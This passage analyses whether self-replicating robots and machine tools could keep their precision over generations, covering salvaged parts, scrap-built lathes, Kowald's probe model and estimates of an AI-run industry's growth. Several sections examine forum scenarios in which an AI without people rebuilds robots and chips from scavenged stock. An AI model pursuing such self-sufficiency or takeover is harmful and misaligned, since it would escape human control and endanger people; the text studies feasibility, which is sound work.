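Makers of humanoid robots have similar plans. In early 2025 the Texas firm Apptronik arranged for the manufacturer Jabil to build its robots, which were intended to help build more of their own kind later. Figure, in California, announced a factory for up to 12,000 humanoids a year and said that its robots would work on the line. These announcements described plans rather than measured results. Suppliers still provide the robots' chips, bearings and other precise components, and people design the production lines and deal with faults. A Columbia University research robot, also reported in 2025, grows by adding bars to its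 body, but it too starts with finished modules.

The machine-tool industry comes closer to copying precision itself. Freitas and Merkle note that Yamazaki Mazak's automated production systems cut parts for the same kinds of computer-controlled machine that make up those systems. The parts are precise, and the resulting machines are good enough to sell. But people maintain the machines and check the results, and the factory can buy gauges and bearings from suppliers. Mazak's record therefore shows that machines, people and suppliers can together maintain precision, but not how much of that work the machines could do alone.

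A small experiment could begin to separate these contributions. A builder could set a RepRap's two horizontal axes 5 milliradians out of square, an error of 0.5 mm over a 100 mm part, which is well above the printer's random error. The printer would then make the parts for a copy, which the builder would assemble without using the adjusting screws or correcting any part. If the copy's axes were 2 milliradians out of square in the same direction, *g* for squareness would be roughly 0.4. Repeating the experiment with the adjusting screws and callipers would show how much of the correction came from the person using them.

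## What can be rebuilt from scavenged parts

A RepRap needs belts, steel rods and callipers from factories. If those factories closed, many of their products would remain in garages, offices and scrapyards, and some writers on AI risk have asked how much a few robots could rebuild with them.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online forum post, argues that an AI could rule a world without people only if it had robots to do the work. It proposes that robots build more robots, identifies chip factories as the main difficulty, and guesses that this might take about a year. That plan starts with a whole country's industry, but other proponents start with much less, such as an AI on a single chip, a solar panel and one or two remotely operated robots. The first robot builds a crude second one from car parts, the pair find parts for two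 more, and the number of robots keeps doubling. These proponents point out that solar panels last about 30 years and well-kept processors can last for decades, which would leave time to work out how to make everything else. Sceptics suspect that each crude copy would be clumsier than the robot that built it.

The robots would also break down. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. Nobody could run such a robot at a profit today, but Lee thinks an AI that needed only a thousand robots could cope with weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing the robots.

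### A stock of stored precision

A salvaged bearing keeps the precision it was ground to even after the factory that made it is gone, but it serves only one robot, until it wears out. A gauge block, a small steel block with two polished faces a known distance apart, hardly changes when used to check thousands of parts, so every generation of robots could use the same blocks. Good references would also help the first robots start below the recovery threshold, the error above which each generation is less precise than the last.

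The table gives rough figures for parts a scavenger might find. A ball screw is a lead screw whose nut runs on steel balls, and an encoder measures position by counting fine lines on a scale.

| Part | Typical error when new | How it ages | A simple test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ball bearing | Wobbles by up to 10 μm | Dirt, rust and knocks pit the tracks | Turn it slowly and feel for rough spots |
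| Ball screw | 20 to 50 μm over 300 mm | The nut gets loose where it travels most | Reverse the screw and see how far it turns before the nut moves |
| Ground shaft, 20 mm | Up to 13 μm in diameter | It bends, rusts or gets grooves | Roll it on a flat plate and look for light underneath |
| Gauge block, 25 mm | 0.3 μm | It rusts, and its length can creep by about 0.06 μm a year | Compare it with a 10 mm and a 15 mm block stacked together |
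| Granite surface plate | 2 to 8 μm | It wears hollow where people use it most | Compare it with two other plates |
| Encoder with a glass scale | 3 to 5 μm over a metre | Dirt collects and the electronics fail, but the glass barely changes | Step a bar of fixed length along the scale and compare the readings |
| Helium-neon laser | About 2 parts in a million in wavelength | It loses gas until it stops working | See whether it still lights up red |
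| Quartz clock | 20 parts in a million, or about 2 seconds a day | It drifts by a few parts in a million, mostly in the first year | Time a star as it passes behind a chimney each night |

Most of these tests compare a part with itself or with others of its kind, so they don't need a good instrument. Bearing balls, for example, can roll along two straight bars that are slightly further apart at one end. If the gap widens by 1 μm for every millimetre, a ball 1 μm bigger than another drops through 1 mm further along, so the builder can compare their sizes without knowing how wide the gap is.

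A worn micrometer can't detect the small difference in length between a gauge block and a stack of two others whose marked lengths add up to the same total. To measure it, a builder can stand the stack beside the single block and lay a flat piece of glass across both. Under light of one colour, dark bands appear, and each band marks a change of about 0.3 μm in the gap under the glass. If blocks from several factories agree this closely, they probably don't share an error.

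A scavenged helium-neon laser hardly needs testing, because neon atoms fix its wavelength, though the builder still has to allow for the temperature and pressure of the air. Laser pointers are much easier to find, but their wavelengths differ from one another by around 1%, so a metre based on the wavelength printed on the label could be a centimetre out. A scavenged clock can be checked against a star, which passes behind the same chimney every 23 hours, 56 minutes and 4 seconds when viewed from a fixed spot. Timing the star to within a second over ten nights gives the clock's rate to about one part in a million.

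A stock of salvaged ball bearings lasts longer under lighter loads. By the usual formula for metal fatigue, a bearing's life varies with the inverse cube of its load, so halving the load makes it last eight times as long. The formula doesn't cover rust and dirt, which may ruin many salvaged bearings before fatigue does.

Mechanical parts can outlast the electronics around them. A reader of Crowe's *Rediscover Lost Knowledge* (2012) described buying a computer-controlled milling machine from 1982 for the price of scrap. Rats had nested in it and its electronics were long dead, but the ball screws and chromed slides were still good after thirty years. The reader got it working again with new motor drives and a thrift-shop computer.

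### Why worn parts don't add up as new ones do

The root-sum-square rule for tolerance stack-up works only if errors are centred on the design size, but wear shifts them off centre because it only removes metal. Pins get thinner and holes get wider, so every joint gets looser.

Suppose a robot arm has ten pin joints in a row, each with 20 μm of play when new, give or take 10 μm. The rule predicts a total of 200 μm, give or take 32, and the worst case is 300 μm. Now suppose the parts are salvaged, and each pin and each hole has lost between 0 and 50 μm. On average, that adds 50 μm of play to every joint, so the typical total is 700 μm. This is more than twice the worst case, which covers only parts that would pass inspection.

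A scrap heap also mixes parts from different makers. If half the holes come from a factory that made them 30 μm larger, the sizes cluster around two values, and a formula based on a single bell curve fits neither group.

Sorting parts from a large heap helps the builder match them. If the most worn pins go into the least worn holes, every joint ends up with about 70 μm of play. The joints are then alike, but the arm is still 700 μm loose because sorting doesn't replace the metal that has worn away. To remove the play, the builder has to fit the parts to each other, either by cutting the holes round again and making larger pins or by packing the gaps. Eigenheer (2013), in *building my own gingery metal lathe*, describes a home-made lathe that chattered and cut very roughly until he put thin brass shims around the spindle's bushings, the sleeves in which it turns. He reports that the shims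 made a huge difference.

Fitted pins, like bearing caps bored in place on an engine, aren't interchangeable, so robots built this way would probably spend much of their time measuring and fitting.

### Machine tools made from scrap

Eigenheer's lathe follows a design by Dave Gingery, who wrote a seven-book series on building a metalworking shop from scrap. According to brainwagon, the reader first builds a charcoal furnace from a bucket, then melts down old lawnmower engines or ladders, casts the first parts in sand, and scrapes them flat against a surface plate. The lathe in *gingery lathe* contains metal from a grandmother's mower and a pool ladder that its builder found by the road.

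These lathes can be surprisingly accurate. In *Gingery Lathe and Accessories*, VTsteam (2013) reports turning a 12-inch test bar whose diameter varied by less than half a thousandth of an inch (13 μm) from end to end. VTsteam tested only for taper and used a dial caliper, which can barely show so small a difference. Still, VTsteam had expected to need to correct the tailstock, which supports the far end of the work, and didn't have to.

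The lathe's alignment comes from how the builder bores it. The headstock, which holds the spindle, needs a hole parallel to the bed. The builder first scrapes the headstock so that it slides closely along the bed, then sets up a boring bar in a temporary support, only roughly in line. The lead screw pushes the headstock along the bed and onto the turning bar. Because the headstock can move only along the bed, the hole comes out parallel to the bed even if the bar isn't. A crooked bar makes the hole slightly oval. If the bar is one degree off, a 25 mm hole is about 4 μm narrower one way than the other. The finished headstock then carries the bar that bores the tailstock, so the two holes line up.

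VTsteam's lathe still used some factory-made parts, including a motor from a scrapped clothes dryer and manufactured bearings for the temporary support. Eigenheer's spindle ran in bronze bushings. He drilled the holes in his first headstock pattern out of line and had to correct the pattern and cast the part again, which a builder with a furnace can do by melting down the failed casting.

Lucien Yeomans, a Chicago engineer, found a way to build large lathes quickly for making artillery shells in the First World War. His patent, *Lathe or the like* (Yeomans, 1915), describes rough castings with oversized holes. The builder props ready-made bushings exactly in position inside the holes and pours molten type metal around them. This alloy, which printers used for casting letters, expands as it cools and locks the bushings in place. Ordinary factory-made shafting serves as the guide rails, so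 the castings need almost no machining.

The patent describes metal castings, but Yeomans also built lathes with concrete frames. Concrete shrinks by roughly half a millimetre per metre as it dries. According to Crowe, Yeomans let the frame shrink before aligning the metal parts. *Multimachine "Concrete" Lathe* reports that workers could assemble a 10-ton lathe in 7.5 hours, a job that might otherwise take six months. It also credits the machines with millions of "highly accurate" shells but gives no measurements. Engineering for Change's *Finished! A construction manual for an open-source, low-cost screw-cutting lathe* (2011) describes the lathes as cheap enough to be considered disposable. Yeomans won a Scott award for the method in 1917 (Franklin Institute, *Lucien I. Yeomans*).

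A disposable lathe doesn't have to stay accurate for long, but robots that kept a concrete lathe for decades would have to realign it from time to time. Yarchive's *machine base materials* warns that concrete can take years to settle, and that the later changes are too large to ignore in a precise machine.

Pat Delany, a Texan inventor, revived Yeomans's method for workshops in poor countries. He had already designed the Multimachine, a combined lathe, mill and drill made from scrapped engine blocks. As Delany explains in *MultiMachine, an open-source machine tool*, the car factory bored the cylinders parallel to each other and square to the top of the block. For less than $50, an engine shop will enlarge one cylinder to fit roller bearings, working to half a thousandth of an inch (13 μm) on a 4-inch hole. A piece of pipe can serve as the spindle.

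That figure describes the hole, not the parts that the finished machine cuts. Delany warns that a few barely adequate fits can together make a machine chatter too badly to use, and that the builder may never find the cause. The builder also gets the bearings and a cheap dial indicator for checking alignment from outside, and an engine shop re-bores the block. Without that shop, robots would have to bore the block themselves, perhaps by sliding it along a bed as Gingery's builders do with the headstock.

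Hackaday's *Concrete Lathe Turns Metal* (2025) describes a lathe whose builder cast the concrete in 3D-printed moulds. It cuts metal and can make a tapered thread, but it runs on bought linear rails. The concrete lathes get their weight and stiffness from the concrete and their precision from a few factory-made parts. Gingery's lathe is more encouraging for the salvage scenario, because much of its alignment comes from the building procedure.

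### Robots that take parts from other robots

The Columbia University robots that grow by adding bars come closer to the scenario in another way. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024) built them from identical motorized bars that can extend from 28 cm to 43 cm. A magnet at each end turns freely, so bars can join at many angles without careful alignment.

Six separate bars crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. Each step was shorter than before but took 16 seconds instead of 36. In another test, a robot dropped a bar that had lost power and replaced it with one it found nearby.

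A person controlled the robots from a keyboard throughout. Robots also helped other bars fold into tetrahedra, but this worked in only three of ten attempts, even after much adjustment of the setup. In 2,000 computer simulations of bars moving at random, none formed a tetrahedron within 20 minutes.

The experiments measured speed, not precision. Every bar was the same ready-made module, so any bar could replace any other, and each contained over $200 of materials. Growing in a scrapyard would be much harder, because the robots would have to make unmatched parts work together, such as a car's window motor and a printer's guide shaft.

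### What robots could learn to make again

A builder with iron and abrasives can regain most of a machine's geometry. The methods described earlier for making flat plates, squares, screws and divided circles don't require a more accurate machine or reference, and neither does making slides or plain bearings. Robots could make iron surface plates even if no granite ones survived. Amateur astronomers grind telescope mirrors by hand to within a fraction of a wavelength of light.

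Rolling bearings are harder to make. Balls get rounder as they roll between two plates with abrasive, so making them doesn't require a rounder ball as a reference. But they need clean, very hard steel, or they soon pit. Electric motors need copper wire and good insulation. They can be built without the rare metals in modern magnets, but they then tend to be heavier. Robots could rule new encoder scales with a dividing engine, and simple gas lasers would require glassblowing, pure gases and good mirrors. Making all of these parts would take a small industry, but not a worldwide one.

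Advanced chips require a far longer chain of suppliers. Their silicon can contain no more than about one unwanted atom in a billion, and the machines that print the circuits depend on extremely precise optics and pure chemicals. Lapping can't remove impurities, but zone refining can purify silicon without any purer material to start from. A heater moves a narrow molten band along a bar of silicon and sweeps many impurities to one end, leaving the rest of the bar purer with each pass. Boron hardly moves, however, so the silicon also needs chemical treatment.

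Some proponents of the salvage scenario suggest drawing circuits with electron beams, which is much slower than printing them but needs simpler machines. Robots could also start with cruder chips. The first commercial microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors with features around 10 μm across. A chip like that could control a motor but couldn't run an AI.

Missing know-how could delay chip-making as much as missing machines. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because much of the knowledge isn't written down. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, replies that companies will probably have trained AI systems on that knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable systems could relearn the rest by experiment.

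### How long salvaged chips would last

Until the robots could make advanced chips, they would have to live off the existing stock. Suppose there are *S* usable processors, each robot needs *c* of them, and the population starts at *N* robots and doubles every year. If no chips fail, the stock lasts

*t* = log₂(*S*/*cN*) years.

With a stock of a billion processors, one for each robot, and 1,000 robots to begin with, *t* is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 years. The last column of the table assumes that each year a tenth of the working processors fail and 5% of those in storage become unusable. Both rates and the size of the stock are guesses.

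| Processors per robot | Years if none fail | Years with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

The number of processors each robot needs matters most. Some proponents think one good chip could run a robot, while others expect an AI to need thousands. Finding ten times as many chips would add only about three years, because a population that doubles every year uses half of its total supply in the last year.

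Scavenged processors could last much longer if the robots stopped multiplying. A population that grew to a million in ten years and then stayed that size, with one processor per robot and the same failure rates, could run on the billion scavenged processors for more than a century.

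## The argument that copying errors must stop replicating machines

Sceptics of the salvage scenario suspect that each robot would be clumsier than the one that built it. Kowald, a researcher on ageing at Newcastle University, generalised this suspicion to explain why nobody has found an alien probe in the solar system, although probes that copied themselves at every star could fill the galaxy within a few million years. He argues that copying errors stop every such line of probes while it is still near its origin.

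Kowald's argument applies Orgel's error catastrophe to machines. The errors are physical. A probe cuts, welds and weighs with limited accuracy, so its copy is slightly worse than the original, even if the stored plans never change.

### Kowald's model

Kowald calls his model a toy, because too little is known about self-replicating machines to make a realistic one. A probe's function, *S*, starts at 1 and falls with each generation *n*:

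*S*(*n*) = *q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Here *q* is the share of its parent's function that each copy keeps. Worse probes also take longer to copy themselves:

*T*(*n*) = *k*/(*S*(*n*) − *S*<sub>d</sub>).

*T* is the copying time, *k* sets the overall speed, and *S*<sub>d</sub> is the level of function at which copying fails altogether. Kowald sets *q* to 0.95, *k* to 425 years and *S*<sub>d</sub> to 0.1. Each generation then loses 5% of its function, and the first copy takes 500 years. The last column of the table shows how many machines there would be if their number doubled every generation.

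| Generation | Function left | Years to copy | Machines after that many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 | 2 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 | 1 million |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 | 1 billion |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 | 1 trillion |
| 45 | 9.9% | Copying stops | 35 trillion |

Kowald assumes that the stars are 5 light years apart and that the probes fly at 1% of the speed of light. The probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. They never get past 225 light years, a distance that probes without copying errors would reach in 45,000 years.

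### What the model assumes

In this model, function falls towards zero for any *q* below 1, so it assumes that decline is inevitable and can't be used to show it. Kowald raises this objection himself and answers it with an economic argument rather than a better formula.

Rewriting the model in terms of lost function, *L* = 1 − *S*, shows where the assumption comes in:

*L*(next) = *qL* + (1 − *q*).

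This is the generation model from earlier, with a carry-over factor *g* of 0.95 and a fresh error *s* of 5%. The loss settles at *s*/(1 − *g*), which is 5%/0.05, or 100%. Any other *q* would give the same result, because the formula makes *s* equal to 1 − *g*. In a workshop, the two need not be related this way. Suppose each copy still loses 5% afresh, but measuring and adjusting remove half of the loss it would have inherited. Then *g* is 0.5, the loss settles at 10%, and copying takes about 530 years however many generations go by. With the same fresh loss, the machines could keep replicating at any *g* below about 0.944, though very slowly near that limit.

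The range of 225 light years also depends heavily on the 5% loss per generation, which Kowald chose as an illustration. With a 1% loss, copying would last for 229 generations. With a 0.01% loss, it would last for about 23,000, enough to cross the galaxy in steps of 5 light years.

Ellery (2025) replies to Kowald in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*. He argues that error-correcting codes would protect the probes' plans, but Kowald had already excluded the plans from his argument. Ellery's other reply, that precision measurement and calibration could maintain the quality of manufacture, does address the argument, but it is only one sentence long and supported only by a popular history of precision engineering.

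### Would designers accept decline?

Kowald concedes that a probe could in principle avoid the catastrophe, as living cells do, but he thinks nobody would bother to build one. The longest-lived animals live for 100 to 200 years, and people who had abolished ageing might average 1,000 before an accident killed them. Even perfect probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, so designers would care mostly about nearby stars and about speed. Greater accuracy slows copying, because the probe has to reject more parts and build more inspection equipment. Designers would therefore accept lower accuracy to copy faster, and Kowald expects the fastest design to be too inaccurate for a stable line of probes.

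That last step is the weak one, because the argument doesn't establish which side of the stability threshold the fastest design falls on. Kowald draws the trade-off as a curve without numbers, and he agrees that too little accuracy also slows copying.

His own model shows how much extra copying time perfect accuracy would justify. On the way to 50 light years, the declining probes take an average of 660 years per copy, so perfectly accurate probes would get there sooner if their accuracy added less than a third to the original 500 years. Perfect accuracy would be worth having for a distance of 100 light years even if it nearly doubled the copying time, and for 200 even if it made copying take six times as long. Designers who wanted to see only the nearest few stars might well accept decline, but those who planned on twenty or more generations would have to be very impatient to do so.

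The argument from lifespans is also weak for factories on one planet. If copying takes months, the people or AI systems in charge will see the tenth generation within a few years, so they will have good reason to care how well it works.

### Depth of copying and number of copies

Even if Kowald is right about the 5%, thirty doublings still make a billion machines, long before copying stops. Slower copying would become a problem sooner. By generation 30, each copy takes about seven times as long as the first one did, and thirty successive generations take three times as long in total as they would without decline.

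But few of the billion machines would be that far removed from the original. If there is one machine at the start and every machine makes one copy per round, there are eight machines after three rounds. One is the original, three are copies of it, three are copies of copies, and only one is three copies away from the original. The average machine is 1.5 copies away, half the number of rounds. After 30 rounds the average is 15, and only one of the billion machines is 30 copies away.

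On Kowald's figures, a machine at depth 15 has 46% of its function left and takes 2.3 times as long to copy as the first generation did. The true average depth would be lower than 15, because the earlier, better machines would copy faster than the later ones. This holds only if old machines keep working, but they don't have to last very long. If each wears out after seven copies, the average depth is still only between 15 and 16.

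A builder could also stop the deepest machines from copying themselves. If machines at depth 20 stopped copying, the total after 30 rounds would be only about 2% smaller. Ellery proposes a cap on generations for another reason, to keep probes from multiplying out of control. He calls it a Hayflick limit, after the limit on how many times human cells divide in culture.

Space probes have less freedom here, because travelling farther takes more generations of copying. A probe line that hops 5 light years at a time reaches 225 light years after 45 generations. A sphere of that radius contains perhaps 200,000 stars, so most of the 35 trillion machines in the table would have nowhere new to go. Ellery (2024) estimates in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* that filling the galaxy would take only 23 generations. If every probe makes three copies, the 23rd generation does have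 94 billion members, about one per star, and each would keep 31% of its function even in Kowald's model. But to spread across the galaxy in 23 steps, probes would have to fly thousands of light years at a time.

Making more copies raises the risk of a rare accident, such as a change in the program that makes a probe multiply without limit. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion acts of copying. Wiley thinks the risk is manageable because computers already copy vastly more data than that with almost no uncorrected mistakes. This is good evidence about copying plans, but not about making bearings, whose gradual drift depends on the number of successive generations rather than the total number of copies.

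It is easy to confuse the number of copies with the number of generations. In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) considers a factory ship that carries a stock of the parts it can't make. Marinko divides the stock by the parts needed for each copy and calls the result the number of generations, but it is the number of copies. If the population doubles each generation, parts for 1,000 copies run out in the tenth generation.

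### Copying references from a few masters

The gauges that check the machines can have a much lower depth than the machines themselves. Countries already organize measurement this way, with a national laboratory at the top of the chain of checks. If one master gauge is used to make 1,000 others, each of those to make 1,000 more, and each of these to make another 1,000, the last round produces a billion gauges, one for every machine, and each is only three copies from the master.

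If each copying step adds a random error of 0.5 μm, the final gauges are typically out by 0.9 μm, compared with the 2.7 μm calculated earlier for 30 copies in a row. If the error is the same at every step, they are out by 1.5 μm instead of 15 μm. The top of the chain doesn't have to be an object. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* notes that since 2019 all seven base units of the international system, including the kilogram, have been defined by fixed constants of nature.

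Bodies seem to keep depth low in a similar way. If one stem cell had to produce a trillion cells one at a time, it would divide about a trillion times and could pick up a mutation at each division. *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism* calculates that a tissue can make *N* cells with no more than log₂(*N*) + 2 divisions along any line of descent, or about 42 for a trillion cells. To do this, the tissue needs several intermediate cell types, which divide more slowly the closer they are to the stem cell.

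A fault in a master gauge reaches every gauge below it, so a careful builder would keep several independent masters and compare them.

### The Autofac

Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replicator much closer to an ordinary workshop. His Autofac, which exists only as a design, is a metal shed about a metre cubed that weighs around 50 kg. It contains a small lathe, mill, grinder and heat-treating oven, along with a two-armed robot 30 cm tall. An AI system in a distant data centre runs most of it.

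The Autofac takes in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and builds another Autofac in about five weeks. It can do this at least seven times before it wears out. Feynman estimated the five weeks by starting with the time a machinist would need to build all the machines in a shop, which is about a year. Machines a fifth of the usual size work five times as fast, and a robot gains another factor of four by never resting. He then doubled the resulting time because robots are clumsy. The one-year estimate is the least certain number, since it comes from the price of machine tools and the opinion of one professional machinist.

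Feynman would put the first Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. There would be a thousand after a year and a billion after three years, or thirty doublings. The Autofacs would eventually make their own steel, but each new one would still need an imported "starter pack" of about a kilogram of electronics, grinding wheels and other things they can't make.

A reader asked how much precision each generation would lose, and whether an Autofac could take a drill bit 0.03125 inch across, accurate to a tenth of a thousandth of an inch (2.5 μm), and make another just as accurate from the same material. If not, the bit would have to go in the package, along with many other things, until the Autofac was merely assembling bought parts.

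Feynman replied that between 1750 and 1840 engineers worked out how to make precise tools from less precise ones. "We just have to apply such methods a little bit at every generation," he wrote, and precision would stay constant. The reader objected that those methods need lapping and optics, which weren't on the equipment list. Feynman answered that the robot could lap by hand, and added abrasive powder to the list. For optics, he thought it was enough to look along an edge, or to press a part against a surface plate and see whether light gets under it.

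### What lapping covers and what it leaves open

Feynman is right about flat, straight and square surfaces, and the robot doesn't have to lap them perfectly. If each copy adds 5 μm of error and lapping then removes half of the total, the error settles at 5 μm. But "a little bit" can be too little, because the error settles at 45 μm if lapping removes only a tenth.

The drill bit also needs the right diameter, and lapping plates together doesn't provide a unit of length. The Autofac's equipment includes precision hand tools, but if every Autofac copied its gauges from its parent's, some gauges would be 30 copies removed from the original. Under Feynman's plan, every machine is already shipped a starter pack, so the simplest fix is to include a small gauge block in each pack, made from a few masters.

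The small scale makes the job harder. Feynman says that accuracy stays the same when a machine shrinks, but this can only be true relative to the machine's size. If a full-sized shaft has a tolerance of 10 μm, one a fifth as big needs 2 μm for an equivalent fit, while dust and abrasive grains stay the same size. The Autofac also has to grind its own ball bearings. *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) counts these among the hardest parts for a replicator to make.

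Another reader raised the problem of tool wear, pointing out that cutting tools are a major cost in any machine shop. Modern shops mostly use carbide, which the Autofac can't make, so Feynman would go back to steel. The robot would soften a worn tool by heating it, cut a new edge and harden it again. This is a sound old method, but hardening slightly changes the size of steel and can warp it, so the robot would have to grind the tool to size afterwards.

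Lapping can't show whether the steel is hard enough, either. Hardness depends on the temperature of the oven, so if thermometers drift from one generation to the next, the machines could make drills of exactly the right size that go blunt at once. Plain carbon steel hardens when cooled quickly from a little above 770°C, the temperature at which iron stops being magnetic, so the machines could check the thermometer with a magnet. The high-speed steel Feynman has in mind needs around 1,200°C, which a magnet can't check, and it contains metals that the Autofac would have to import. A test cut in a known piece of steel would reveal a soft drill of either kind.

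Inspection can go wrong too. One reader of Feynman's post had worked at a company that spent over a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its robots loaded parts into measuring machines. Sometimes a part wasn't quite clean, so the machine measured the dirt, the system made a false correction, and the next one or two parts were scrap. Operators also spent 30 to 60 minutes getting parts back to size after changing the cutting edges. The automated cells still produced more than manual ones. Feynman accepted the description and hoped that each such problem would need solving only once, since every Autofac could share the solution, but he admitted that he couldn't prove it.

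### Inspecting and rejecting copies

A line of machines can survive many bad copies if something catches them. Suppose each machine makes *m* copies before it wears out, and a fraction *y* of them pass inspection. Each machine then leaves *my* working successors, so the line grows only if

*my* > 1.

An Autofac that makes seven copies needs more than one in seven of them (about 14%) to pass. It leaves 3.5 successors on average if half pass, but only 0.7 if a tenth pass, and then the line dies out, however good the survivors are. Similarly, Ellery says that probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail.

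Marinko argues that life can replicate because it tolerates errors and discards most of its offspring, while machines have to meet tolerances on a schedule. But machines could also discard many of their copies. An Autofac with a pass rate of 20% would still leave 1.4 successors, each requiring five 60 kg packages, less whatever the robot could reuse.

Rejecting bad parts wastes much less than rejecting whole machines. Suppose an Autofac has 1,000 parts and a single bad one ruins it. If 99.9% of the parts are good, 37% of the finished machines work, and *my* is 2.6. If only 99% are good, about one machine in 23,000 works, and replication stops. A robot that measures every part before fitting it, and remakes the bad ones, can make the second case better than the first.

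Whether Kowald's decline can happen depends on what the inspector compares the copies with. If the inspector tests only whether a new machine runs, machines can get steadily worse and still pass. If the pass rate starts at 90% and falls by a twentieth of its value each generation, *my* drops below 1 at the 36th generation. If the inspector instead holds every copy to the original tolerances, inaccurate copies are rejected and inaccuracy can't build up in the survivors.

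The condition must still hold for the worst machine that passes inspection. If one in five copies made by a machine at the edge of its tolerances passes, the line is safe. If only one in ten passes, the tolerances are too loose, and the builder has to tighten them or correct the machine before it starts copying. This still relies on gauges and tests that don't drift with the machines.

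## How much the control of accuracy would slow an AI-run industry

Measuring parts and remaking the bad ones takes machine time that a factory could use to build more machines. How much this slows growth depends on how fast an industry without human workers could otherwise expand. Two sets of estimates put its doubling time at about a year.

### How fast machines could make more machines

Davidson and Hadshar ask how quickly robots could double in number if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies, and physical technology stayed as it is today. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Their first method compares the value of factories with the value of their output. In 2022 US manufacturers held physical capital worth about twice their output that year, which suggests a doubling time of two years if all that output went into new factories. The two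 think AI management could make the same factories two to four times as productive, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

Their second method starts with a single robot. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only the use of existing factories. An industry growing this fast would have to build new ones, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap planning and design by AI shortens it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first, and describe the whole analysis as a rough research note.

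*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how many dollars of steel go into each dollar's worth of cars. Binder takes the 2017 tables for 398 industries, adds data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out, and assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. The mathematics comes from von Neumann, who published a model of a self-expanding economy a few years before he lectured on self-reproducing machines.

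An economy with only one product, an all-purpose machine, shows how the calculation works. Suppose each dollar of output uses up *a* = 0.52 dollars of materials and energy and needs *k* = 0.75 dollars' worth of machines, and a fraction *d* = 0.05 of the machines wear out each year. After paying for materials, the economy has 48 cents left for every 75 cents of machines, enough to add 64% to its stock in a year. Replacing worn machines takes 5%, so the growth rate is

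*r* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d* = 0.64 − 0.05 = 0.59 per year.

The doubling time is 0.69/*r*, or about 1.2 years. These inputs are invented to match Binder's main result. He reaches that result in steps, which the table shows for factories that run around the clock except for maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
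| Robots and computers in place of workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and a shift away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 1.2 |

These figures follow a May 2026 revision in which Binder made the robot and computing costs more realistic and the growth rates fell moderately. In his August article for AI Frontiers, he puts the doubling time at well under two years with construction delays, and closer to two years than one if the economy gave up fossil fuels at today's costs. He expects considerably faster growth if production methods change to suit robots.

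The rates are for an economy already rearranged for growth, with far more machinery and construction than today's. Binder estimates that, starting from the present economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also assumes that AI can do all the work. A forum user who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that his analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

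### The accuracy that the figures already include

Neither estimate has a term for accuracy. Both assume that a new lathe works as well as the one that made it.

But the data come from an economy that already pays to keep its machines accurate. If a foundry scraps one casting in twenty, the tables include the iron for all twenty. Measuring machines count as equipment, calibration counts as a service that factories buy, and worn-out lathes count as depreciation. Inspectors count as labour, which Binder replaces with robots and computing. Subtracting the whole cost of quality control from his growth rate would count most of it twice. The correction should cover only what an AI-run industry would spend or waste beyond what factories spend and waste now.

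Extra wear from running machines day and night seems to matter little. The main estimate assumes that machines depreciate by the same amount each year however much they run. When Binder instead made depreciation proportional to output, the growth rate at the round-the-clock level was only about 0.025 per year lower. A fast-growing industry would also have young machines, with nearly half of those in the one-product economy less than a year old. And machines that never stop don't have to warm up every morning, which removes one source of drift.

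Lost skill is a more likely source of extra cost. The tables record what factories pay their workers, but not a good machinist's ability to notice an odd sound or a dull tool in time to save the part. If the robots that replaced machinists were worse at noticing such problems, they would scrap more parts than the data imply, or need more measuring to prevent the waste.

### A rough calculation of the extra cost

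Industry-wide totals for measurement, scrap and rework are hard to find, partly because firms record much of this spending as ordinary production costs. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) cites a car manufacturer whose automated quality system cut inspection costs by 78% and production costs by 52%. If these unusually large savings hold up, they suggest that automation could lower the cost of accuracy as well as raise it, but they don't show what other factories spend.

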